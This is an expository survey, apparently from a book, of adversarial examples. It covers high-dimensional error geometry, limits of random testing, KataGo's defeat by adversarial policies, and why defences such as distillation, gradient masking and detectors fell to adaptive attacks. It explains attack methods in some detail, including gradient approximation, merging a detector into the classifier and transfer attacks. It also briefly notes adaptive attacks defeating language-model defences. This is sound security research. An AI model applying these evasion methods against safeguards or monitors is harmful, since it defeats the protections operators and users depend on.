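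Ford and colleagues checked the flat-boundary formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then compared the formula's predicted distance to the nearest error with the shortest distance PGD could find. The two distances were close for most images. In one example, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph with σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error was at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. This estimate covers only the "miniature poodle" class. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an image classified as "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024.

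These results support the conjecture that adversarial examples are rare, but "pocket" is probably the wrong word for the regions they occupy. Ford and colleagues drew slices of image space that each passed through three points: an original image, an error found with noise, and an error found with PGD. Both errors lay in the same connected region, which had a nearly straight edge. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier moved a digit progressively further along the gradient's sign and found wrong answers across a wide, continuous range of ε. They pointed out that broad regions also make transfer easier to understand, since two networks would be unlikely to share a set of tiny, precisely placed pockets.

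The formula only requires the boundary to be roughly flat. The scores on either side can still vary in complicated ways, so a flat boundary is consistent with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that a network's gradient changes a lot between an image and its adversarial version.

### A network with no errors in 20 million tests

Nobody knows the exact data distribution of photographs, so it is hard to say how rare an error is. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by using an artificial task. The model had to classify points from two spheres with the same centre in a 500-dimensional space, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million random points and tested it on 20 million more, and it made no errors on the test points.

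They then attacked it with a form of PGD that moves a point along its own sphere, so the result is always a valid input with an unambiguous label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the two closest points in a random sample of 10,000 were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how this can happen. It computes α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀², where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's are learned, and classifies the point as on the outer sphere if the total exceeds 1. On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the α's. The network makes no errors only if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 α's were outside that range, but Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 1 in 10²⁰.

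A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the α's that are too high and those that are too low average out, as in the 100-input classifier. An attacker can shift the length onto the coordinates whose α's are too high, and the network then misclassifies a point from the inner sphere as being on the outer one.

Further training didn't fix this, and in one experiment it introduced the errors. Gilmer and colleagues started the network with every α correct and trained it as usual. The average loss on test data fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. Training minimizes an average over random points, and errors this rare add almost nothing to that average.

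They also proved that no model can keep its errors far from typical points on the spheres unless its error rate is extremely low. For any model, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of dimensions. Errors are farthest from other points on average when they form a cap around a pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap with even 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million raises the limit only to about 0.23.

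The theorem doesn't apply straightforwardly to real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of digits had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So a model could make just as many mistakes on MNIST and be far harder to attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples. Geometry explains how errors can be both rare and close to ordinary inputs. The explanations in the previous section, such as non-robust features, address why real networks' errors are so close.

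### Inputs that the data never contain

The attack on the spheres stayed within the data distribution, but many adversarial examples lie outside it, which is another reason normal use doesn't reveal them. Tanay and Griffin argued that the decision boundary can lie close to the data in directions in which the data hardly vary. Ordinary images therefore don't cross the boundary in those directions, and random noise seldom moves an image far enough along one of them to cross it.

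*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tested how much this matters on a fully controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data. The network's ordinary test errors were close to the true border between the classes, on images that people also found difficult. Its adversarial errors were almost everywhere and often looked like obvious mistakes. Restricting the attack to inputs that the data could contain reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and most of the rest resembled ordinary errors on hard images. On this task, then, a test set of any size would have missed most of the adversarial errors.

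Training and normal operation use only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A small digit classifier has 2⁶²⁷² possible inputs, since each of the 784 pixels takes eight bits (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020, *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*), while the MNIST digit dataset has 60,000 training images.

### What random tests can establish

A tester who tries N random inputs and sees no failure can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/N. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. For Gilmer and colleagues' 20 million points, this means fewer than about 1.5 failures per 10 million.

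This result is solid for random inputs and would be enough for many engineering purposes, but it doesn't cover an attacker, who can submit the same known failure every time. Berghoff and colleagues note that a test set gives only heuristic guarantees about performance on new data and no formal statement about robustness. They write that adversarial examples rarely arise by chance, but attackers can search for them efficiently.

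Testing noisy copies of a single image comes closer to the attacker's question, but the computation required grows quickly. The table applies the flat-boundary formula to noise with σ = 0.1.

| Noisy copies tested without an error | Failure rate (95% confidence) | Distance to nearest error if the boundary is flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | below 3 in 1,000 | at least 0.27 |
| 1 million | below 3 in 1 million | at least 0.45 |
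| 1 billion | below 3 in 1 billion | at least 0.58 |

Running a million times as many tests roughly doubles the distance. Even this assurance depends on the boundary being flat, because all billion tests could miss a small enough region of errors right beside the image.

Testers can use random noise to show that a model is vulnerable, but not to show that it is safe. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for any model. For a given error rate in noise, errors are farthest from the typical noisy image when the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications is flat. So if a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

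### Training on noise

If noise so rarely causes an error, training on noisy images should do little to remove the errors. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with two maxout networks for MNIST. They trained one on images with each pixel randomly moved up or down by a fixed ε, and the other on images with a random amount between −ε and ε added to each pixel. They then ran the gradient-sign attack on both.

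| Training | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Pixels moved by ε up or down at random | 86.2% |
| Random amount between −ε and ε added | 90.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 17.9% |

In the second row, random moves change every pixel by the attack's ε of 0.25, so they differ from the attack only in their signs. Random signs are as likely to help the network as to hurt it, and in many cases the noisy image was easier to classify than the clean one. In a linear model with 784 equal weights, random signs typically produce 1/28 of the worst-case shift, so training on them prepares the model for a much weaker disturbance than the attack.

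Noise helped more in later experiments. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness, and on Kindermans and Staats's task it reduced adversarial errors about as much as restricting the attack to realistic inputs did. The size of the noise relative to the attack probably explains much of the difference from earlier results. Ford and colleagues trained with σ up to 0.4, which on CIFAR-10 gives noise with a typical length of up to 22, and looked for errors only within a distance of 1. By the flat-boundary formula, a network that correctly classifies 99% of images with noise of σ = 0.4 has its nearest error at about 0.93, near the edge of the range they searched. For noise of 0.25 per pixel on MNIST, the formula gives 0.58, but the gradient-sign attack moved each digit a distance of 7.

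Noise training therefore moves errors farther from clean inputs only if the noise is much larger than the attack and the network learns to classify noisy inputs correctly. The second condition is hard to meet. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Noise may have worked so well for Kindermans and Staats because they had nearly unlimited data.

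### Ordinary changes that are not random

The coin-toss argument assumes that each value changes independently of the others. Many everyday changes, such as fog, new lighting or compression, alter thousands of pixels in a coordinated way, so the effects on the score may not cancel.

Ford and colleagues found inputs of this kind by accident. An ImageNet network they had trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on pictures with severe noise, but only 10% accurate on the published version of the same benchmark, which stores the noisy pictures as compressed JPEG files. People can barely see the difference between the two versions. In one case the network went from 99% confidence in "space shuttle" to 52% in "submarine". Nobody had designed the compression to fool the network, so such inputs can turn up in normal operation, although here the heavy noise had already made the pictures harder to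 classify.

Some unaltered photographs fool models. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues presented ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 such photographs. They downloaded large numbers of pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and showed them to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They deleted every picture that it classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class a probability above 15%. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) adds that they then removed by hand pictures with several objects, and that the collection covers 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Steven Basart, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, reports in a thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), that the pictures also fool models that were not used to select them.

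ImageNet-A challenges the claim that such inputs don't turn up, because every picture in it is a real photograph. But the collection doesn't show how often such pictures occur, because its makers kept only the failures and needed a huge supply of pictures to find them. If they had started from the original ImageNet test set, some classes would have had no pictures left after the first round of filtering. The thesis also notes that those test images tend to be simple, clear close-ups, so a high score on them probably overstates how well a model does on everyday photographs.

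These pictures also differ from the perturbed images in the rest of this section because they are difficult inputs on which the model makes ordinary errors, and most of them needn't be close to an image that the model gets right. Like perturbed images, though, they are found by searching. A model that gets 1% of pictures wrong will fail on about ten in a thousand, and an attacker who can try a thousand pictures on a surrogate can keep those ten. The attacker needs no gradient and leaves no trace of tampering, which also makes the pictures hard to catch for any detector that looks for unusual inputs.

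### The Go program that lost to a weak player

The last case, which doesn't involve small perturbations, is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its record against strong opponents showed no sign of a serious weakness.

Tony Wang and colleagues looked for such inputs in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program. It won mainly by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then surrounding the ring. KataGo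 did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the group.

The attack could still succeed even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, also learned the strategy and won convincingly without a computer's help against several superhuman programs, so the attack didn't depend on exact, computer-generated moves.

The strategy was presumably absent from normal play because it is bad Go. A competent opponent punishes it, so neither strong players nor copies of KataGo had any reason to try it, and KataGo's training games would rarely have contained such positions. Every move was legal and easy to make, so the positions were rare only until a player had a reason to seek them out. High dimensionality explains why camera noise doesn't produce adversarial images by chance, but it doesn't protect against such a player.

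KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested the result by training an earlier adversary further against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The adversary won 65% of games with another ring attack. In February 2024 the main developer added positions from that attack as well. A new adversary, which produced a larger and more oblong ring, still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

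The win rates were lower than against the original program, so the additional training made the attack harder. But KataGo had not learned the general rule that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group. The successive attacks differed mainly in the shape of the stones inside the ring, which hardly affects the correct play and gives human players no difficulty.

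## Why have defences failed once the attacker knew them?

KataGo's developers trained it on the attacks they had seen, and new adversaries still found ways to win. Many defences for image classifiers have failed in much the same way. A researcher builds a defence, finds that existing attacks fail against it and reports that the model is robust. But the people who designed those attacks knew nothing about the defence. Someone who does know about it can change the attack, often only slightly, and still find adversarial examples.

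Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender later changes anything, the attacker can adapt again. The defender has to show that no attack method works, because the attacker needs only one that does.

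### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation, one of the best-known early defences. Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network by training a small one to reproduce the large one's probabilities. Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size. Its designers hoped that learning from probabilities instead of plain labels would make the second network's output change more smoothly around each example.

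The method depends on a constant T, called the temperature, which divides the raw scores before softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T).

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The defender then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image. A picture of a 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
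3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Put the second network into use with T = 1.

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed the drop to the model's gradients, which distillation could shrink by a factor of 10³⁰. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

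That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the defence had mostly changed the scale of the scores. In a problem with two classes, an ordinary network gives the right class a probability of 99% when its raw score is 4.6 higher than the other one. Training at T = 100 divides this lead by 100 before computing the probability, so the network has to learn a lead of 460 to reach 99%. The lead is still 460 when the defender sets T back to 1. That is far beyond the point at which 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient of cross-entropy to zero, so an attack that follows this gradient makes no progress.

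Measurements on real networks agreed with this account. On average, the absolute values of the raw scores added up to 5.8 in an undistilled network and 482 in a distilled one. But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which is highest, so scaling alone leaves the decision boundary where it was.

The main change to the attack was to divide the scores by T again before computing the gradient. With that and two smaller changes, the pixel attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits, altering about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. These results give no sign that distillation helped, although the comparison slightly favours the attack on the distilled network because Carlini and Wagner had tuned it for that network.

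Carlini and Wagner's later attack avoids this problem by computing its loss from raw scores. With it, they found an adversarial example for every image they tried on distilled networks, under all three norms. The average L2 perturbation was 2.2 on MNIST, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary network, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.33. Although the CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, a perturbation of 0.60 still changes each value by less than three of the 255 brightness steps on average.

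The original tests had also seemed to show that raising the temperature T gave more protection, which is usually good evidence that a defence works. The pixel attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With the stronger attack, though, the temperature had no effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example (the correlation was −0.05), so raising it had only made the old attack fail more often.

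Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, requiring the wrong class to lead by a large margin (κ = 40), and nearly all of them also fooled the distilled network. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder. The fast gradient sign method still failed after dividing by T, and they could not explain why.

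### Useless gradients, surviving errors

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker while the adversarial examples remain. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be doing this:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps. The longer attack is stronger, so it must be getting stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
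- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation. With no limit, an attacker could swap in a picture of something else, so the success rate should reach 100%.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these.

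To see how common masked gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model stated in the defence's own paper.

Several of these defences put a step with no usable gradient in front of the classifier. Suppose the step rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth. Brightnesses of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect and backpropagation returns a gradient of zero. Over larger changes, the rounded value rises about as fast as the original. The attacker can therefore run the real rounding when computing the model's answer, but treat the rounded value as equal to the original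 when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each iteration of the attack but good enough over many iterations. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

Other defences added randomness to the model, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, as someone designing a sticker for a road sign averages over many views.

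| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image cleaning (best of five methods) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

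Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its designers wanted to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. In their own tests, adversarial examples transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%, which was one of the warning signs. Adversarial training without the encoding gives roughly 50% accuracy at the same budget. Adding the encoding made the model weaker because it had trained against an attack that couldn't find its worst errors.

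The paper that introduced random resizing considered an attack over more of the random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". PixelDefend uses a second network to move each image towards a more probable one, and its paper likewise described the chain of computations as too long to differentiate. Attackers defeated both defences by approximating the calculations that the papers had ruled out.

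Not every attack in the survey fully succeeded. Against Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST similar to PixelDefend, the best attack worked only 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues could build examples that would defeat a perfect version of the defence, but the real version was imprecise enough to disrupt them. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute their claims.

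### Why a detector is one more constraint

A defender might settle for rejecting altered inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists, one who knows its design but not its parameters, and one who knows both.

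Some detectors failed even against an attacker who did not know about them. One of these examined the network's inner layers and caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version the testers could train caught 81%, but it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Six of the ten detectors did much worse in this test than their designers had expected.

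Others looked excellent until the attacker took them into account. One was a separate network that learned to tell clean digits from altered ones, and it caught 98% of the altered digits. To beat it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an extra class called "adversarial". The score of the extra class is

(D + 1) × (highest score of any ordinary class),

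where D is the detector's output, which is positive when it suspects an attack. Say the highest ordinary score is 8. If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.5, it scores 4 and loses. Any input that the merged model assigns to an ordinary wrong class has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector. The usual attack on the merged model succeeded every time, and the average L2 perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

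A linear example shows why an attacker may need only a slightly larger perturbation to evade a detector as well as fool the classifier. Suppose the cosine of the angle between the direction that fools the classifier most efficiently and the direction to which the detector responds is 0.3. The attacker can remove the component of the perturbation that lies along the detector's direction, so that the detector's score doesn't change. The remainder is 95% as effective for its length, because √(1 − 0.3²) is about 0.95, so the perturbation has to be about 5% longer. If the cosine were 0.9, it would have to be 2.3 times as long. A detector is a serious obstacle only if it responds to almost the same changes that fool the classifier.

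Many detectors responded to incidental side effects of the attacks. One relied on a statistical analysis showing that altered MNIST digits differed from clean ones in components that hardly vary in the data. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the pixels along the edge of the picture, which are nearly always blank in MNIST. The attacks happened to darken these pixels slightly, so an attacker who knows how the detector works can evade it by leaving them unchanged. The difference did not appear in CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank border.

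With full knowledge of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped noticeably only on simple data. The detector that was hardest to evade ran the network repeatedly while switching off random units, and rejected any image on which the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the examples from the merged-model attack, because it computed the variation from probabilities instead of raw scores, which gave the attack a badly scaled loss. Carlini and Wagner replaced that loss with the ordinary attack loss, averaged over many copies of the network with random units switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. The perturbations had to be about five times as large on CIFAR-10, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner regarded this detector as the only one of the ten that they hadn't completely broken.

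There is also a theoretical reason to distrust impressive detectors. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust to perturbations of size ε could build a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2. Suppose that the detector accepts every clean image, and that the system either correctly classifies or rejects any input within ε of a clean image. The new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of a suspicious image for an input that the detector accepts, and returns the class the system gives that input. If the suspicious image is within ε/2 of its clean original, the search will find an accepted input, because the original is in the region searched. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so if the detector accepts that input, its class must be right.

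Nobody could run this classifier, because the search would take far too long. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, so researchers can use the theorem to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. Either those 12 teams had unknowingly solved a much harder problem, or they had not tested their detectors against strong enough attacks.

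### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

These failures changed how researchers tested their work. Almost no new defences were tested against some adaptive attack in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had made the defences any better. They picked thirteen from three major conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) that clearly illustrated different ideas, and reported on all thirteen. For each, they read the paper and the code, guessed where the defence might fail, designed a loss to exploit that weakness and revised it when the attack fell short.

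Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences, although nearly all had withstood adaptive attacks by their own designers. In most cases, the defended model was no more accurate under attack than a model with no defence. Before publication, they offered to share their attacks or adversarial examples with the designers. One team didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. The thirteen defences were chosen for variety, so the results can't show how often defences fail in general. Tramèr and colleagues also don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless.

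The successful attacks required no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some evaluations used a loss for which even a perfect optimizer could reach the best value without finding an adversarial example. Several designers added adversarial training to their defence and got a less robust model than adversarial training alone would have produced, as had happened with thermometer encoding.

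One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to mask gradients. In each layer it keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can alter which values are kept and make the output jump. It appeared two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown that masked gradients offer little protection. When a loss is this hard to differentiate, the attacker can sometimes do better with a black-box method that doesn't use gradients.

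To evade detectors, Tramèr and colleagues often took an ordinary image of another class and altered their input until one of the network's inner layers represented the two almost identically. A detector that inspects that layer then receives nearly the same values as it would for a normal image of the other class.

The main conclusion of "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" was that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each of the thirteen defences it examined needed its own attack.

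### The record since 2024

Newer defences have repeated the same errors. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini examined Sabre, a defence accepted that year by a leading security conference, and found clear signs of gradient masking, caused by a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced accuracy under attack to zero. The designers revised the defence twice in response, and each time changing one more line defeated it. Later that year, a group including Carlini and Tramèr studied a defence that combined predictions from several layers of a network on noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. It had seemed promising partly because attacks on it produced patterns that people could recognize as the target class. However, its randomness and its way of combining predictions masked gradients, and standard adaptive techniques removed most of its reported robustness.

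In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks got past twelve recent language-model defences, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations.

Privacy research has repeated the same mistake with a different kind of attack. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) studied defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a face recognition model's training photographs. Researchers had usually tested these defences with a fixed attack at its published settings, even when the defence changed the gradients the attack depended on. Smith and colleagues replaced the attack's loss and made its steps ten times larger. On one standard set of faces, the rate of successful reconstructions rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. For a defence called NegLS, it rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

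The figure for reconstructions from the undefended model also rose, from 82.3% to 96.9%, so the standard attack had been too weak for every model, defended or not. NegLS may still offer some privacy, but far less than the original figures suggested.

### Can the defence stay secret?

Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which is known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs's principle. A leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. Designs can leak when employees leave or companies publish papers, and anyone who buys a product can take it apart, as the researchers who attacked Cylance did. By this standard, white-box attacks are a fair test of a defence, even though most real attackers don't have a copy of the model and its defence. Athalye and colleagues think that a convincing threat model should at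 least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries.

The surveys also tested attackers who lacked full access to the defended network. Carlini and Wagner gave an attacker and a defender separate halves of the MNIST training images. The defender used a network with a built-in detector, and the attacker, who knew the design, trained a copy. Examples made on the copy fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, with an average perturbation of 5.3. The same kind of transfer attack had needed 5.1 without any detector, while an attacker with full access to the defended network needed only 2.26. Hiding the weights therefore increased the required perturbation much more than adding the detector did, but the attack still worked. In another case, an attacker with just 5% of the training data for building a copy of the detector did as well as one with full access.

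Secrecy also failed to protect the large commercial models that Zhang and colleagues fooled with old transfer attacks. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent these attacks, because the model misreads the image and its answer reflects that misreading.

Secrecy can still help for a while against attackers who don't adapt. The detector that switches off random units caught 95% of strong adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it. It would presumably also stop many people who run published attacks unmodified. Athalye and colleagues accept that one of the image-cleaning defences may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it processes the picture.

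How long the advantage lasts depends on what the attacker can observe and how quickly the defender can change the secret. A company that runs a detector on its own servers can limit queries and replace the detector when attacks begin to get through, which forces attackers to do some of their work again. This helps less if attackers can test images on a private account first, or if examples made for the old detector also fool the new one. If the detector is installed on customers' computers, an attacker can extract a copy and try as many inputs as they like without the company seeing a query.

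## What must a defender understand to anticipate attacks?

Many designers of broken defences had searched for attacks themselves and found none. Outsiders then broke the same defences, often with well-known methods. A common conclusion in computer security is that defenders need attackers' intuition, a sense of where a system is likely to fail that tells them where to search. The argument has four steps:

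1. An attacker needs only one input that works, whereas the defender has to handle every input an attacker might choose.
2. Normal use and ordinary tests rarely turn up the inputs that work.
3. The defender therefore has to look for them deliberately.
4. Nobody can try every possible input, so success depends on looking where an attacker would look.

Defenders have a harder task than attackers, because they have to cover all the inputs that would be worth an attacker's effort. This is slightly less than Goodfellow and Papernot require in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, where they explain that a model resists adversarial examples only if it gives good outputs for every possible input, while most models work well on only a tiny share of the inputs they could receive. One failure is enough for an intruder at a guarded door, or for a malware author whose trick thousands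 of people can copy, but a spammer gains almost nothing from a day's work that gets a single email through. Working out which inputs are worth an attacker's effort already takes some knowledge of attackers.

A defender who has studied a model's weights still has to search for attacks. Berghoff and colleagues point out that nobody can translate the inside of a deep network directly into terms that show how it works, so defenders essentially discover attacks only when the model behaves incorrectly. Theory rarely helps either, because an adversarial example is the solution to a complicated optimization problem, and researchers have no good general tools for describing such solutions. According to Goodfellow and Papernot, this makes it hard to argue that a defence has ruled out adversarial examples.

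The search doesn't always require intuition. Anyone who can run the software can use PGD to break an undefended image classifier. Intuition starts to matter when a standard attack fails, because the tester then has to decide whether the model is robust or the attack was unsuitable. The designers of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke mostly misjudged this.

Designers may miss attacks on their own defences because of incentives as well as lack of skill. If they find an attack that works, they have to start again instead of publishing, so they have a reason to stop searching early. If incentives are the main problem, giving the testing to people with no stake in the defence would probably help more than teaching designers to think differently.

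### Can people see what will fool a machine?

If adversarial images look at least faintly like the things a model mistakes them for, a defender could perhaps find dangerous inputs by eye. This would be the easiest way to develop an intuition for attacks.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can guess a machine's wrong answers. They ran eight online experiments with 1,800 participants in total. The first used 48 meaningless patterns that AlexNet classified as familiar objects, such as "pinwheel" or "bagel". Participants saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's own and one drawn at random from the other 47, and guessed which was AlexNet's. They chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

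The second experiment was harder because the wrong label was AlexNet's second choice. For a round golden blob, participants had to choose between "bagel" and "pretzel". Two more experiments offered all 48 labels, and in one of them the researchers asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine. The remaining experiments used altered handwritten digits, images that looked like television static, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and 3D computer models of objects, such as an orange whose surface texture made a network classify it as a power drill.

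Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers recalculated the results in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) as the average share of images on which people and the machine agreed.

| Images | Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
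| Patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns | Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns | "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | Match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Choose from 9 other digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
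| Solid objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are many labels. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels for 48 images will match the machine about once. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, and half of those with exactly one. By this count, about 45% of participants guessing at random would agree with the machine. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of the images.

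Both measures are correct. The original one shows that people's guesses are related to the machine's answers, and the recalculated one shows that the relation is usually too weak to be of much use. Agreement also varied between patterns. One pattern that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" looked like a chain-link fence, and most people said so, but on 21 of the 48 patterns agreement was no better than chance.

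Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using crude features such as colour to eliminate unlikely labels. They tested this by showing participants ten of the patterns with four labels for each, including the network's. The network had chosen its labels from 1,000 classes with over 99% confidence, and had classified one pattern, an orange curve, as a "volcano". When the other three labels were random, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other labels shared an obvious feature with the pattern ("lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve), this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

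Four further experiments varied the images. For the same ten classes, people agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns that looked most like the class and below chance on those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. Agreement was close to chance on patterns made to fool a digit classifier. Dujmović and colleagues also generated their own static-like images, and people didn't agree with the network above chance on any of them. They then chose 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People still agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance when the alternative labels were plausible, so the features that make an attack transfer between networks needn't mean anything to people.

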